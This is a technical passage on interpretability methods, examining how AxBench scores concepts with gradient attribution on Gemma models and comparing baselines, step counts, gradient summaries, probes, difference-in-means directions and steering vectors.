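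These passages expose detectors that only match words, and also detectors that recognize the writer instead of the concept. GPT-4o-mini wrote every positive in the training data and Gemma wrote every negative, so a classifier could learn to tell the two writers apart and ignore the concept. It would then confuse the hard negatives with positives, because GPT-4o-mini wrote those too. If it separated the two writers perfectly and half of the test negatives were hard, it would rank positives above ordinary negatives every time and above hard negatives half the time. Its AUROC would be 0.75, which is respectable for a classifier that ignores the concept. Any supervised method in AxBench could take this shortcut, but it matters more for gradient methods because a faithful attribution would highlight whatever in the passage is typical of GPT-4o-mini.

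In a second detection test, AxBench repeats the negatives until there are 100 for each positive. This is closer to most real searches, where fewer than one passage in a hundred contains the concept.

### The head and the gradients behind it

Wu and colleagues train the head on one vector per passage, the hidden representation of the last token at the last layer. If $h_n^{(m)}$ is that vector, with $n$ the last position and $m$ the last layer, and $y$ is the label (1 for present, 0 for absent), training minimises

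$$\mathcal L = \text{BCE}\big(y,\ \Phi(h_n^{(m)})\big).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the head and BCE is binary cross-entropy, a loss that grows as a prediction becomes more confidently wrong. Wu and colleagues call the head "linear" but also describe it as a network with two linear layers. Two linear layers with nothing nonlinear between them are equivalent to one, because $W_2(W_1h)=(W_2W_1)h$, but a ReLU between them would make the head nonlinear. The formula also doesn't specify whether $\Phi$ outputs a probability, on which BCE is normally defined, or a raw score that the software converts to a probability inside the loss. If $\Phi$ outputs a raw score, its gradients would not shrink when the final sigmoid saturates.

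Their procedure for scoring a new passage, at layer 10 for example, has these steps:

1. Run the passage through Gemma and keep the hidden representation of every token at layer 10.
2. Continue to the last layer and apply the head to the last token there.
3. Differentiate the head's output with respect to each of the stored representations.
4. For each token, add up the absolute values of the entries of its gradient.
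5. Take the highest token score as the score of the passage.

The gradient in step 3 passes back through all the layers between layer 10 and the head. The output is therefore a nonlinear function of the stored representations even if the head is linear, so gradient scores can differ from those of a linear probe at layer 10. The head receives only the last token's vector. If a passage mentions the concept in its third sentence, the head can use that information only if attention carries it to the last token. Because each block adds to the running vector instead of overwriting it, the last token's layer-10 representation is the only one that feeds directly into the vector the head receives. The last token may get a large gradient for that reason alone, whatever the passage is about.

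The step that should give input-times-gradient its name is missing. Written out, the token score is

$$g_t=\sum_{k=1}^{d}\left|\frac{\partial F}{\partial h_{t,k}}\right| ,$$

which is the size of the gradient with no multiplication by the input. A teaching notebook by Potts, one of AxBench's co-authors, implements the usual method and returns the gradient times the input. The missing factor could be a slip in the description or a real feature of the computation, and the released code, not the appendix, has the final word on which formula produced the published scores.

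I×G and gradient size can give the same position very different scores. Take the earlier classifier, $F=\text{sigmoid}(3a+b-1)$, and a passage without the bridge, where $a=0$ and $b=0.5$. The slope of the sigmoid is 0.235, so the gradient with respect to $a$ is 0.705. I×G multiplies this by $a=0$, so the position scores 0. Gradient size alone gives it 0.705, the highest score in the passage, because writing a bridge into that position would raise the output. Gradient size therefore measures how much a position could matter. Ancona and colleagues drew the same distinction in their example of two investments, between the next dollar and the dollars already invested.

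For IG, Wu and colleagues do multiply by $h_t-h'_t$. They start from the embedding of a single space token and take 50 steps, or 5 for the 9B model because computing power was limited. Each step must run through Gemma's upper layers, since the head comes after them. (Their formula omits those layers and applies $\Phi$ directly to the interpolated representation, presumably as shorthand.) They then sum absolute values again, so entries of +3 and −3, which would cancel in ordinary IG, contribute 6. The token scores can no longer be negative and no longer add up to $F(h)-F(h')$, so completeness is lost even before pooling.

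Wu and colleagues are also inconsistent about pooling. They specify the maximum when defining detection and describing the gradient methods, but refer to the mean when describing their experiments. The two give very different scores for a 120-token passage with one relevant word.

### What the tuning varied

Poor settings for training a head could make a good method perform badly, so Wu and colleagues searched for settings separately for each method that needs training. For the gradient methods, they varied the *batch size* (the number of passages used for each update of the weights), the *learning rate* (which sets the size of the updates) and the number of *epochs* (passes through the training set). They fixed the *weight decay*, which shrinks the weights slightly at each update. They used AdamW, a standard optimiser, with a learning rate that changes linearly during training.

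| Setting | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 18, 36, 72, 144 | 18, 36, 72, 144 |
| Learning rate | 0.0002, 0.0004, 0.0008, 0.001, 0.004 | 0.00002, 0.00004, 0.00008, 0.0001, 0.0004 |
| Epochs | 12, 24, 48, 72 | 12, 24, 48, 72 |
| Weight decay | 0.0002 (fixed) | 0.0002 (fixed) |

For the 2B model they chose a batch size of 36 and 24 epochs. With 144 passages, that means four updates per epoch and 96 updates in total to train a head. They marked two learning rates, 0.0004 and 0.0008. I×G and IG share a column, so the second value may belong to the other method or the other layer. For the 9B model they chose 72 epochs, the largest value in the grid, so longer training might have scored higher.

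Each grid has 80 combinations if all the values can be combined freely. Wu and colleagues compared settings on a small dataset of ten concepts per site and kept the one with the best detection AUC. The ten concepts overlap with the 500 in the main test, which is poor practice in principle but can't have changed the results much. Ten concepts are 2% of 500, so even if tuning raised their AUROC by 0.2 each, the overall average would rise by only 0.004.

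A more serious weakness is how little ten concepts can tell us. Suppose each has 38 positive and 38 negative test passages, and a detector guesses. The standard deviation of its AUROC on one concept is

$$\sqrt{\frac{38+38+1}{12\cdot38\cdot38}}\approx0.067,$$

and that of the average over ten independent concepts is about 0.021. If all 80 settings were guessing independently, the best of them would still average about 0.55. Real settings are not independent, since they share the same passages, so the figure is only a rough guide. But a search like this can't reliably separate settings whose true scores differ by 0.01 or 0.02. It can pick out a learning rate that fails completely, which may be all that Wu and colleagues wanted from it. And the error runs in the method's favour: choosing the luckiest of many settings inflates the score on the tuning concepts.

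The selection rule also tested the head only indirectly, because a gradient method's detection AUC is computed from its pooled gradient scores and not from the head's predictions. An accurate head could therefore lose to a less accurate one whose gradients happened to be larger on positive passages. The published comparison also covers only the gradient scores, so a low score could mean either that the head never learned the concept or that it did and the attribution step lost the information. Scoring the test passages with the head directly would show which problem needs fixing, and it takes one forward pass per passage and no gradients.

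All 80 settings in the search concern how the classifier is trained. The search did not vary the architecture of the head or its position at the last token of the last layer. It also did not vary how gradients become a score, which includes the baseline input, the number of steps, the absolute values and the pooling. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* gives good reason to think that these scoring choices matter at least as much as the training settings. AxBench therefore tests one recipe for gradient attribution with a reasonably tuned head, and a better recipe could score quite differently.

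### A small training set and a large head

A hidden representation in Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 entries, so even a purely linear head has 2,304 weights to fit to 144 passages. Unless the 144 vectors are linearly dependent, a flat boundary can separate any subset of them from the rest. The head can therefore fit any labels perfectly, even random or mistaken ones, so high accuracy on the training set is no evidence that it has found the concept.

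Weight decay, the usual protection against overfitting, does almost nothing at the value used here, 0.0002. Each AdamW update shrinks the weights by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay. At a learning rate of 0.0004, that fraction is $0.0004\times0.0002=8\times10^{-8}$, so 96 updates shrink the weights by less than 0.001% in total. The number of epochs therefore limits overfitting far more than weight decay does. For the linear probe, Wu and colleagues tried several weight decays, up to 0.1 for the 2B model.

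A classifier trained on few passages is not necessarily bad. Wu and colleagues tested their own method, ReFT-r1, with 6 to 144 training passages, using the ten tuning concepts and three random seeds. ReFT-r1 learns one direction per concept and uses it for both detection and steering. Its scores levelled off as the number of passages grew, and it detected concepts well with far fewer than 144. But ReFT-r1 scores every token at the layer under study, whereas the head uses only the last token at the end of the network. They did not run this experiment on the head, so how many passages it needs is unknown.

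Overfitting also causes a problem for gradient scores that it doesn't cause for ordinary classification. Once a head classifies every training passage correctly, it can lower the cross-entropy further only by becoming more confident, so more training mostly pushes its probabilities towards 0 and 1, which makes saturation worse. An extra 48 epochs can leave the head's ranking of passages almost unchanged and still shrink the gradients of the probability, most of all on the passages where the head is surest that the concept is present.

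## Choosing the baseline input, the number of steps and the summary of each gradient

After training the classifier head, we still have to make four choices before we can score a token. We have to choose whether to differentiate the head's raw score or its probability, which baseline input IG starts from, how many steps it takes, and how to reduce a gradient with thousands of entries to one number. Most of the options have arguments for them, and those arguments conflict, so it helps to test the options on a classifier for which we already know the right answer.

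### A test with planted words

Usually nobody knows which words a classifier relies on, so *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* added examples whose labels depended on known tokens to three English datasets with two labels each: SST2, with sentences of about 20 tokens from film reviews; IMDB, with film reviews about ten times as long; and a set of Wikipedia comments, 9% of them toxic. To make these examples, the researchers copied some of the texts, inserted invented tokens at random positions and relabelled each copy according to those tokens, whatever the text expressed. The copies made each dataset 20% larger.

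The team used three labelling rules. In the first and simplest, one of two invented tokens determined the label. In the second, those tokens counted only if a third invented token was also in the text. In the third, both tokens appeared and the label depended on which came first. For the second and third rules, the team also inserted only one token of the pair into some of the original texts without changing the label, so neither token was informative by itself.

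They then trained BERT and LSTM classifiers on the enlarged datasets. BERT is a 2018 language model with 109 million parameters that processes text but does not generate it, and an LSTM is an older, recurrent network. Both correctly labelled at least 99.7% of new texts containing planted tokens. The same architectures trained only on the original data scored 50% on these texts, so only the planted tokens indicated the label. A faithful attribution should therefore rank those tokens highest. The team measured *precision*, the share of top-ranked tokens that were planted, using the top token for the simplest rule and the top two for the others.

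Each model has nine tests, one for each combination of three datasets and three rules. The table shows the range of precision on BERT and the averages over the nine tests.

| Method | BERT, range | BERT, average | LSTM, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.87–1.00 | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| Gradient, mean of entries | 0.34–0.46 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| I×G | 0.29–0.59 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| IG of raw score, from zero | 0.29–0.59 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
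| IG of raw score, from padding token | 0.14–0.79 | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| IG of raw score, from mask token (unknown-word token for the LSTM) | 0.47–0.99 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| IG of probability, from the same token | 0.27–0.80 | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.59–1.00 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

LIME is the only method here that doesn't use gradients. It fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs on copies of the text with random words hidden. Random rankings scored 0.1 or less on the LSTM.

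The ranking of methods on BERT barely helps predict their ranking on the LSTM. The L2 norm of the gradient is nearly perfect on BERT, but on the LSTM it tends to find one token of a pair and miss the other. I×G has a single-token precision of 1.00 on the LSTM but only 0.29 to 0.59 on BERT. Each figure comes from one run of one trained model, so small differences mean little. The results also come from BERT-era classifiers with every weight trained for the task, whereas a concept head sits on top of a frozen model that generates text. I would not assume the numbers hold for Gemma, but the protocol is easy to apply there.

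### Raw score or probability

Write $f$ for the raw score and $p=\text{sigmoid}(f)$ for the probability. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla p = p(1-p)\,\nabla f .$$

This factor is the same for every token, as in the two-token example, so the choice of target cannot change how tokens within one passage rank by I×G or by the size of the gradient. In the planted-word tests, the choice of target indeed made no difference for I×G or either norm.

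For IG, the choice between the raw score and the probability matters because IG of the probability is a weighted average of the raw score's gradients along the path, with the greatest weight at $p=0.5$. If the output crosses 0.5 at a blend of passage and baseline that doesn't resemble real text, that blend has the most influence on the attribution scores. On BERT with the mask token as baseline input, switching from the raw score to the probability lowered average precision from 0.65 to 0.43.

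The raw score is also a better target for comparing passages. With the probability as target, I×G ranked the earlier passage without the bridge above the one with it because of saturation. With the raw score $f=3a+b-1$ as target, the highest token score is 6 in the passage with the bridge and 0.5 in the one without it.

The raw score is a better default than the probability for concept detection. The probability has a unit that is easier to interpret, since complete scores add up to a change in probability. In a classifier with several classes, it also reflects competition between them, which one class's raw score leaves out. But a detector with a single output has no competing classes, and with two outputs one can account for the competition by taking the gradient of the difference between the raw scores.

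### Which baseline input

IG needs a baseline that represents "no information", but every candidate carries some information. The zero vector requires no further choices, but it is not the embedding of any token. Neither is the average embedding, which lies in the middle of the vocabulary. The padding token fills unused positions in a batch, which models usually ignore during training, so its embedding may never have been trained. The mask token is a good choice for BERT, which learned to treat it as a missing word, but most models that generate text were not trained with one.

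For generative models, researchers have used real tokens instead. Wu and colleagues chose a space for AxBench. Spaces are common in training text, but a long run of them looks like code indentation, and more than a fifth of AxBench's concepts concern code. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Wang and Atanasova, 2025) used the end-of-sequence token for four open models because it is neutral and has a consistent definition. A passage made of such tokens is also unusual, but it has no obvious topic.

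The best baseline differs between experiments. In the planted-word tests on BERT, the mask token had the highest average precision. On SST2, however, the padding token beat it on single tokens (0.79 against 0.71) but scored far lower on ordered pairs (0.14 against 0.71). Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, compared baselines on a model that scores how strongly a text expresses goal-directed action. The model is based on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. They measured how far its output moved when they removed the words with the highest attribution scores, and again when they kept only those words. Zero, padding and the average embedding did about equally well, while the mask token was consistently slightly but significantly worse.

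I give more weight to the planted-word experiment, because deletion tests have the weakness that led Sundararajan and colleagues to rely on axioms instead. But the two experiments also differ in model and task, and neither supports a general rule for choosing a baseline input.

Aghababaei and colleagues also check a baseline by feeding it to the classifier and looking at the output. IG explains the difference $F(h)-F(h')$, so if the classifier already finds the baseline half bridge-like, the attributions leave out half of the evidence. A baseline of zeros usually gave the output closest to zero. They also found that the baseline's output varied with the length of the text, because the baseline must have as many tokens as the text. This matters for detection because the total that IG divides among the tokens depends on $F(h')$, so two passages of different lengths can get different totals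 even when the classifier gives them the same output.

#### Why zero may be a poor start for language models

On BERT, IG from zero had the same precision as I×G in all nine tests, with 100 steps or 1,000 and with either target. This may be because BERT applies *layer normalization* to each token's vector before its first layer, which subtracts the mean of the entries and divides by their standard deviation. Halving the vector has almost no effect on the result, and adding the same amount to every entry has none.

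If the attribution starts from the vectors before this normalization step, the output stays constant along nearly the whole path to zero. The gradient keeps the same direction, so one step ranks the tokens exactly as a thousand steps do. Moving along the input vector doesn't change the output, so the gradient is perpendicular to that vector and every I×G score is close to zero. The mean of the gradient's entries is also zero, because adding the same amount to every entry of the input doesn't change the output. Any remaining values come from rounding error and a tiny constant in the normalization formula. The L2 norm avoids this problem because it measures sensitivity in all directions.

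This is an inference from the results. It would explain why the mean and the dot product with the input, which are very different summaries, both fail on BERT, and why they don't fail in the same way on the LSTM, which has no such step.

Gemma and Llama normalize the input to each block but not the running vector itself, so I×G scores on the running vector need not vanish. A path to zero is still awkward, because a vector shrunk to a tenth of its length gives the next block practically the same input as the full vector. Information about the passage therefore still reaches the block until almost the end of the path. A baseline made from real tokens avoids this problem. If the attribution is at layer 10, those tokens should first run through layers 1 to 9, because layer 10 never receives a raw embedding in normal use.

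### How many steps

The completeness gap, which Captum can report, provides a test for the number of steps. It is easiest to read as a share of the total:

$$\text{gap}=\left|\frac{\sum_t\text{IG}_t-\big(F(h)-F(h')\big)}{F(h)-F(h')}\right| .$$

The position of the points where the gradient is taken matters as much as their number. In the earlier example with "Bridge" and "fog", taking the gradient at the end of each interval leaves a gap of 19% with five even steps, 9% with ten and 1.8% with fifty. Taking it at the midpoint of each interval leaves a gap of only 1% with five steps.

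The test works only on signed scores, so software that sums absolute values, as AxBench's formula does, has to compute the gap before taking them. For a passage without the concept, the classifier's output can be almost the same as its output at the baseline input. Dividing the gap by that small difference can give a very large percentage even when the error is harmless, so the undivided gap is more informative. A small gap does not guarantee that each token's score is accurate, because errors in different tokens' scores can cancel.

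Studies of language models have used very different numbers of steps. Aghababaei and colleagues tried 50 to 1,000 steps on RoBERTa and chose 300, after which the gap hardly shrank. Wang and Atanasova tried nine settings from 100 to 1,500 on generative models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They found that Falcon, Llama and Mistral converged at around 500 steps, but Qwen was slower and more variable, so they used 1,000 for it. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) used only seven midpoint steps on Qwen3-32B, a much larger model.

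Atkinson and colleagues gave the model small add-on weights, called *adapters*, that encode the preferences of fictitious characters. They used IG to compare the adapter components behind the model's decisions with those behind its reports about its decisions. The two sets overlapped more in models that reported accurately. The estimated difference in similarity was 0.06 with one step, 0.10 with two or three, 0.31 with four and 0.26 with seven. The confidence interval for the one-step estimate included zero, so they would have missed the effect if they had used only one step.

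| Work | Model | Path | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench | Gemma-2-2B | space token to passage | 50 |
| AxBench | Gemma-2-9B | space token to passage | 5 |
| Aghababaei and colleagues | RoBERTa | zero to text | 300 |
| Wang and Atanasova | Falcon, Llama, Mistral | end-of-sequence token to prompt | 500 |
| Wang and Atanasova | Qwen2.5-7B | end-of-sequence token to prompt | 1,000 |
| Atkinson and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | adapter off to adapter on | 7 |

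Path length probably explains more of this spread than model size does. Replacing every word of a prompt gives the model many strange intermediate inputs. Scaling a small adapter up from zero leaves the text intact, and Atkinson and colleagues also averaged over 50 prompts per task, which evens out some of the error.

By these standards, 50 steps for a whole passage is too few for accurate sums, but it may still be enough for a good ranking. The planted-word precisions were nearly the same at 100 and 1,000 steps, with clear gains only on BERT, for one rule with the probability as target. When Aghababaei and colleagues removed or kept the top-scoring words, the results were practically identical for every setting from 50 steps upward. So I doubt that more steps would have fixed IG's poor results on Gemma-2-2B. The choice of five steps on Gemma-2-9B is harder to justify.

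Even accurate integrals can be of little practical use. Wang and Atanasova gave each model a list of the five input words that mattered most to its answer and asked it to revise its explanation. They counted an explanation as unfaithful if it left out an inserted word that had changed the answer. The rate of unfaithful explanations was 54.8% before revision. After two rounds, it was 36.8% with words chosen by IG, which took hundreds of gradient steps, and 36.6% with words chosen by the last layer's attention weights, which take only a forward pass. It was 37.5% when the model named the words itself.

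### From a gradient to one number

The gradient at a token has as many entries as the token's vector, and there are four common ways to reduce it to a single number. For the gradient $(3,-3,1,-1)$, the mean is 0, the L1 norm (the sum of absolute values) is 8, and the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) is about 4.5. The fourth, which I×G uses, is the dot product of the gradient and the token's vector. For the same gradient, it is 6 if the token's vector is $(1,-1,0,0)$ and 0 if it is $(1,1,0,0)$.

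The mean has the weakest justification. It measures how the output would change if every entry of the token's vector rose by the same amount, which is one arbitrary direction among thousands, and large gradient entries of opposite sign cancel. The norms measure how sensitive the output is to the token in any direction. L2 has a slight theoretical edge because, unlike L1, it stays the same when we rotate the axes of the hidden space, but the two had equal precision on BERT. Unlike the dot product, the norms have no sign, so they cannot separate evidence for the concept from evidence against it, and some researchers have rejected them for that reason.

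The L2 norm also works well on BERT for words that occur naturally in the data rather than being planted by researchers. *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova, 2023) described each text by its five tokens with the largest gradients and grouped similar texts automatically. Of 2,500 IMDB reviews that BERT had labelled negative, 245 contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". One group contained half of these 245 reviews, and 98% of the reviews in that group had a rating. IG did poorly at the same task. So did grouping the reviews by BERT's final hidden representation, where at most 12% of any group had a rating, compared with 10% overall.

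All of these results concern which tokens matter within a text, but a detector has to compare texts, and the norms do this poorly. If the target is the probability, saturation puts the two bridge passages in the wrong order, as it does for I×G. If the target is the raw score, the gradient with respect to $a$ is 3 in both passages, so the norms don't distinguish them. Only the dot product with the raw score as the target puts them in the right order.

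AxBench gives the L1 norm of the gradient as its formula for I×G. This is an excellent choice for a BERT classifier by the planted-word standard, but the arithmetic gives no reason to expect it to rank passages by whether they contain a concept. Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum of two numbers, so the norm may still carry useful information. However, a summary that works well for highlighting words needs a separate test before anyone uses it to detect concepts.

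### Newer variants

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) compared many gradient methods under the same conditions. The task was to find the attention heads and feed-forward blocks responsible for an answer. This differs from detecting a concept, but the comparison involved recent models and careful tuning. It used the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which has 12 task-model pairs, with models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. Each prompt is paired with a second prompt in which a changed detail leads to a different answer, and the second prompt serves as the baseline input.

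The benchmark keeps the components that a method ranks highest and replaces the outputs of the rest with those from the partner prompt. *Faithfulness* is the fraction of the model's preference for the right answer that remains. The main score is the area under the curve of faithfulness against the share of components kept. A random ranking scores about 0.25, and a score can exceed 1 because some components lower the preference for the right answer. Arora and colleagues added a second measure, *compactness*, which is higher when a method keeps the answer right with very few components.

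| Method | Backward passes per example | Main score | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| I×G | 1 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| IG, 5 steps | 5 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| IG, 10 steps | 10 | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| IG, 30 steps | 30 | 1.29 | 0.46 |
| Expected gradients | 1 | 1.31 | 0.46 |
| RelP | 1 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| AttnLRP | 1 | 1.32 | 0.43 |
| GIM | 1 | 1.31 | 0.42 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 1 | 2.06 | 0.48 |

On average, going from five steps to ten makes a large difference and going from ten to thirty makes none, but the harm from using only five steps varies widely by model and task. In a task about which of two people received an object, five steps did no better than random on Qwen2.5-0.5B (0.25), while ten steps scored 1.37. On Gemma-2-2B, a smaller model from the same family as the one for which AxBench used five steps, the average over three tasks rose only from 1.30 to 1.53. When the components were the connections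 between blocks instead of the blocks themselves, the overall score rose only from 1.56 to 1.61. Conductance, the variant of IG that follows the curve through hidden space, scored 0.83, apparently also with five steps, so the choice between the two ways of integrating made little difference.

*Expected gradients* replaces the evenly spaced steps with one random point on the path per example. The errors average out over the 100 to 1,000 examples in each ranking, so it matches IG with a tenth of the compute or less. A concept detector can't average out these errors because it needs a separate score for each passage, so using one random point per passage would make its scores very noisy.

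RelP, AttnLRP and GIM are more promising for detection because they need only one backward pass and no averaging over examples. They build on relevance propagation and change how the gradient flows back through certain operations. All three treat the divisor in layer normalization as a constant, which removes the insensitivity to a vector's length described above. They differ mainly in how they handle attention. RelP also holds the attention weights constant, so a component gets no credit for influencing them. AttnLRP gives half of the credit to the attention weights and half to the information they carry. GIM softens the attention weights during the backward pass because they saturate much as a sigmoid does. The low score for RelP suggests that ignoring a component's influence on the attention weights hurts detection. These methods give up implementation invariance, which seems a reasonable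 trade-off because I×G satisfies that axiom and scores only 0.46.

*Matryoshka attribution* learns the ranking directly by giving every component a trainable score. At each training step, it randomly chooses how many components to keep, partly replaces the others and adjusts the scores to preserve the model's answer. Arora and colleagues prove that with plain gradient descent the first step gives, on average, a reweighted and centred form of IG, and further training improves on it. In these experiments, the method needed 500 training examples per task. It produces one ranking per task, so it could show which components a concept head depends on but would not score a new passage.

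Other variants have done less well. Aghababaei and colleagues tested DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP, which took about a tenth of IG's computing time but picked out influential words less well than IG on all four of their datasets. Sequential IG, which draws a separate path for each word while holding the others fixed, took ten times as long as IG. It improved on IG only for texts of up to about ten tokens, and only by one of their two measures.

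### A tuning order

If the classification head already works on new passages, the experiments suggest first trying the options that have large effects and take little compute, and leaving the number of steps until last.

1. Build a planted-word test. Choose a rare word that the model already knows, since a frozen model cannot learn an invented token, and train a head on passages in which that word alone determines the label. Confirm that the head is almost always right on new passages and that a head trained without the planted word is at chance.
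2. Set aside labelled passages for many concepts as well, because the planted word tests only how well a method ranks tokens within a passage. Fifty concepts would roughly halve the random error in the average AUROC compared with AxBench's ten.
3. Use the raw score as the target.
4. Compare the L2 norm with the dot product, on both tests. One backward pass provides the gradients for both, so this costs almost nothing. If the two tests favour different summaries, use one to detect the concept and the other to highlight it. Adding AttnLRP takes one more pass.
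5. If I×G still does poorly, try IG with two or three baseline inputs, such as zero, the end-of-sequence token and passages that lack the concept. Drop any that the head does not confidently label as lacking the concept, or whose output changes much with length. Fifty midpoint steps are enough for this comparison.
6. Double the number of steps until the ranking of passages stops changing. If the size of the scores matters too, continue until the completeness gap is below 5% on passages that contain the concept.
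7. Run the final recipe once on passages that played no part in the tuning, and score the same passages with the head itself. If the head's own output has the higher AUROC, use it for detection and keep the gradients for locating the concept in the passages it flags.

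## Fitting probes and steering vectors for the same concept

The probes and steering vectors compared here represent a concept as a single vector $w$. The same vector can be used to detect the concept, by taking its dot product with each hidden representation, and to steer the model. These methods learn $w$ from the same labelled passages as the classification head, but each computes it differently.

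### Difference in means and the linear probe

*Difference in means* (DiffMean) is the simplest method. If $H^+$ contains the hidden representations of all tokens in the positive passages and $H^-$ those in the negative ones, then

$$w_{\text{DiffMean}}=\frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{h\in H^+}h\;-\;\frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{h\in H^-}h .$$

Subtracting the averages takes no training and has no settings to tune. Wu and colleagues rescale the result to length 1. Every token counts equally in the averages, including words like "the", so a concept carried by only 5 tokens in 100 contributes a twentieth of its strength to the difference. A writing style that affects all 100 tokens contributes its full strength.

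A *linear probe* is a logistic regression on the same vectors. It minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{BCE}\big(y_i,\ \text{sigmoid}(h_i\cdot w)\big),$$

where each token inherits the label $y_i$ of its passage. Many of these labels are wrong in a sense, since a "the" in a passage about the bridge counts as a positive example. In exchange, the probe gets about 17,000 labelled vectors from 144 passages, while the classification head gets 144. Tokens from one passage resemble each other, so the real advantage is smaller than those numbers suggest. Wu and colleagues also hold the probe's $w$ at length 1 during training, so it can't become ever more confident just by growing longer.

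The two methods can give quite different directions. Suppose a hidden representation has only two entries and

$$h=c\,(1,0)+t\,(1,1),$$

where $c$ is 1 if the passage mentions the Golden Gate Bridge and −1 if it doesn't, and $t$ measures how much the passage reads like travel writing. Here are eight passages, one in each cell.

| Travel writing, $t$ | With the bridge | Without the bridge |
|---|---|---|
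| −3 | (−2, −3) | (−4, −3) |
| −1 | (0, −1) | (−2, −1) |
| 1 | (2, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (4, 3) | (2, 3) |

The means are (1, 0) with the bridge and (−1, 0) without it, so DiffMean gives (2, 0), or (1, 0) when scaled to length 1. Its score for a passage is the first entry, which is −2, 0, 2 or 4 with the bridge and −4, −2, 0 or 2 without it. These ranges overlap, and the AUROC is 11.5/16, or 0.72.

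The probe does better by subtracting the second entry from the first. In the direction (1, −1), every bridge passage scores 1 and every other passage scores −1, so the AUROC is 1. The second entry has the same average in both groups and can't detect the bridge by itself, but subtracting it cancels out the travel writing. When a straight boundary can separate the two groups, logistic regression tends towards the direction with the widest gap between them, which here is (1, −1), 45 degrees away from DiffMean.

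The probe's direction, (1, −1), is less suitable for steering because it adds the bridge and removes travel writing at the same time. For example, the passage at (0, 1) has no bridge and $t=1$. Adding (2, 0) moves it to (2, 1), the bridge passage with the same amount of travel writing. Adding (1, −1), which equals $2(1,0)-(1,1)$, moves it to (1, 0), where $c=1$ but $t=0$.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, give a formula for the relation between the two directions. If both groups follow bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how the entries vary together, then with unlimited data

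$$w_{\text{probe}}\ \propto\ \Sigma^{-1}\,w_{\text{DiffMean}} .$$

If we add independent noise with a variance of 1 to each entry in the example, the formula gives a probe direction of (1, −0.83). With a variance of 20, it gives (1, −0.2), because the second entry is too noisy to cancel much. Marks and Tegmark suggest keeping DiffMean as the concept's direction and applying $\Sigma^{-1}$ only when classifying data like the training data.

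They also tested both directions as interventions on Llama 2 models. With each method, they learned a truth direction from statements about cities, then added it to the hidden representations of false statements about Spanish words. A score of 0 means that the model's verdict did not change, and 1 means that it called the false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. On the 13-billion-parameter model, DiffMean scored 0.77 and the logistic probe 0.13, although the two were about equally accurate at classifying the Spanish statements. On the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were 0.58 and 0.55, so the size of the gap depends on the model.

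Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, found the same trade-off in image classifiers. They added concepts to images, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, and computed each concept's true direction from pairs of images with and without it. DiffMean's direction was closer to the true one, but linear classifiers were better at separating images with the concept from those without it.

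DiffMean recovers the right direction only if everything else is balanced between the two groups. If $t$ averaged 2 higher in the example's bridge passages, DiffMean would become $(2,0)+(2,2)=(4,2)$, which mixes in travel writing. The probe's direction would still be $(1,-1)$. AxBench has this kind of imbalance because different models wrote its positive and negative training passages.

### Adding the direction and choosing its strength

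*Activation addition* is the simple form of steering introduced earlier, applied to every token at one layer:

$$h_i\leftarrow h_i+\alpha w .$$

When $w$ has length 1, this raises the detection score $h_i\cdot w$ by $\alpha$. Wu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to a *steering factor* times the highest score that $w$ reaches on the detection test passages. A factor of 1 therefore adds as much of the concept as the highest-scoring token in those passages contains. This makes steering factors comparable across directions with very different ranges of scores.

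A larger factor adds more of the concept but damages the text more. In *Steerable by Design* (2026), doubling the factor from 0.2 to 0.4 for DiffMean on Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, raised the concept score from 0.50 to 0.82 out of 2. It also lowered a combined score for fluency and following the instruction from 1.01 to 0.25. At a factor of 4, the combined score was 0.04, but the concept score was still rising because the judge found words related to the concept in text that no longer made sense.

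Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain this pattern with a simplified model in which each word belongs to exactly one concept. The probability of the concept rises along an S-shaped curve as $\alpha$ grows. The model's error at predicting ordinary text grows with $\alpha^2$ near zero, because a fully trained model starts at its minimum error. At very large $\alpha$, the normalization step before the output leaves only the direction of $w$, so the model makes the same predictions for every prompt. This last result also holds for real transformers, and experiments on eleven language models mostly matched the first two.

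They recommend first finding the steering strength at which the output breaks down, then searching below it for the strength that expresses the concept most while keeping the prediction error under a set limit. The theory doesn't give a value for this strength, so some search is still needed.

### Learning the vector from the model's own predictions

DiffMean and the probe never look at what the model writes. A *supervised steering vector* (SSV) starts from the text it should produce. During training, the method adds $w$ to every hidden representation at the chosen layer and adjusts it until the model finds the positive responses likely:

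$$\min_w\;-\sum_{t}\log P\big(y_t\mid y_{<t},\,x;\ h_i\leftarrow h_i+w\big),$$

where $x$ is the instruction and $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the response. AxBench prints this formula without the minus sign, which would train the vector to make those responses unlikely. A follow-up by several of the same researchers, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, has the correct sign, so the omission is presumably a misprint.

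SSV and attribution both depend on gradients. SSV adds the same $w$ to the hidden representation at every token, so the gradient of the loss with respect to $w$ is the sum of the loss's gradients with respect to all those representations. I×G also uses gradients with respect to the hidden representations, but they are gradients of a classification head's output. I×G needs new gradients for each passage it scores, while SSV needs them only in training.

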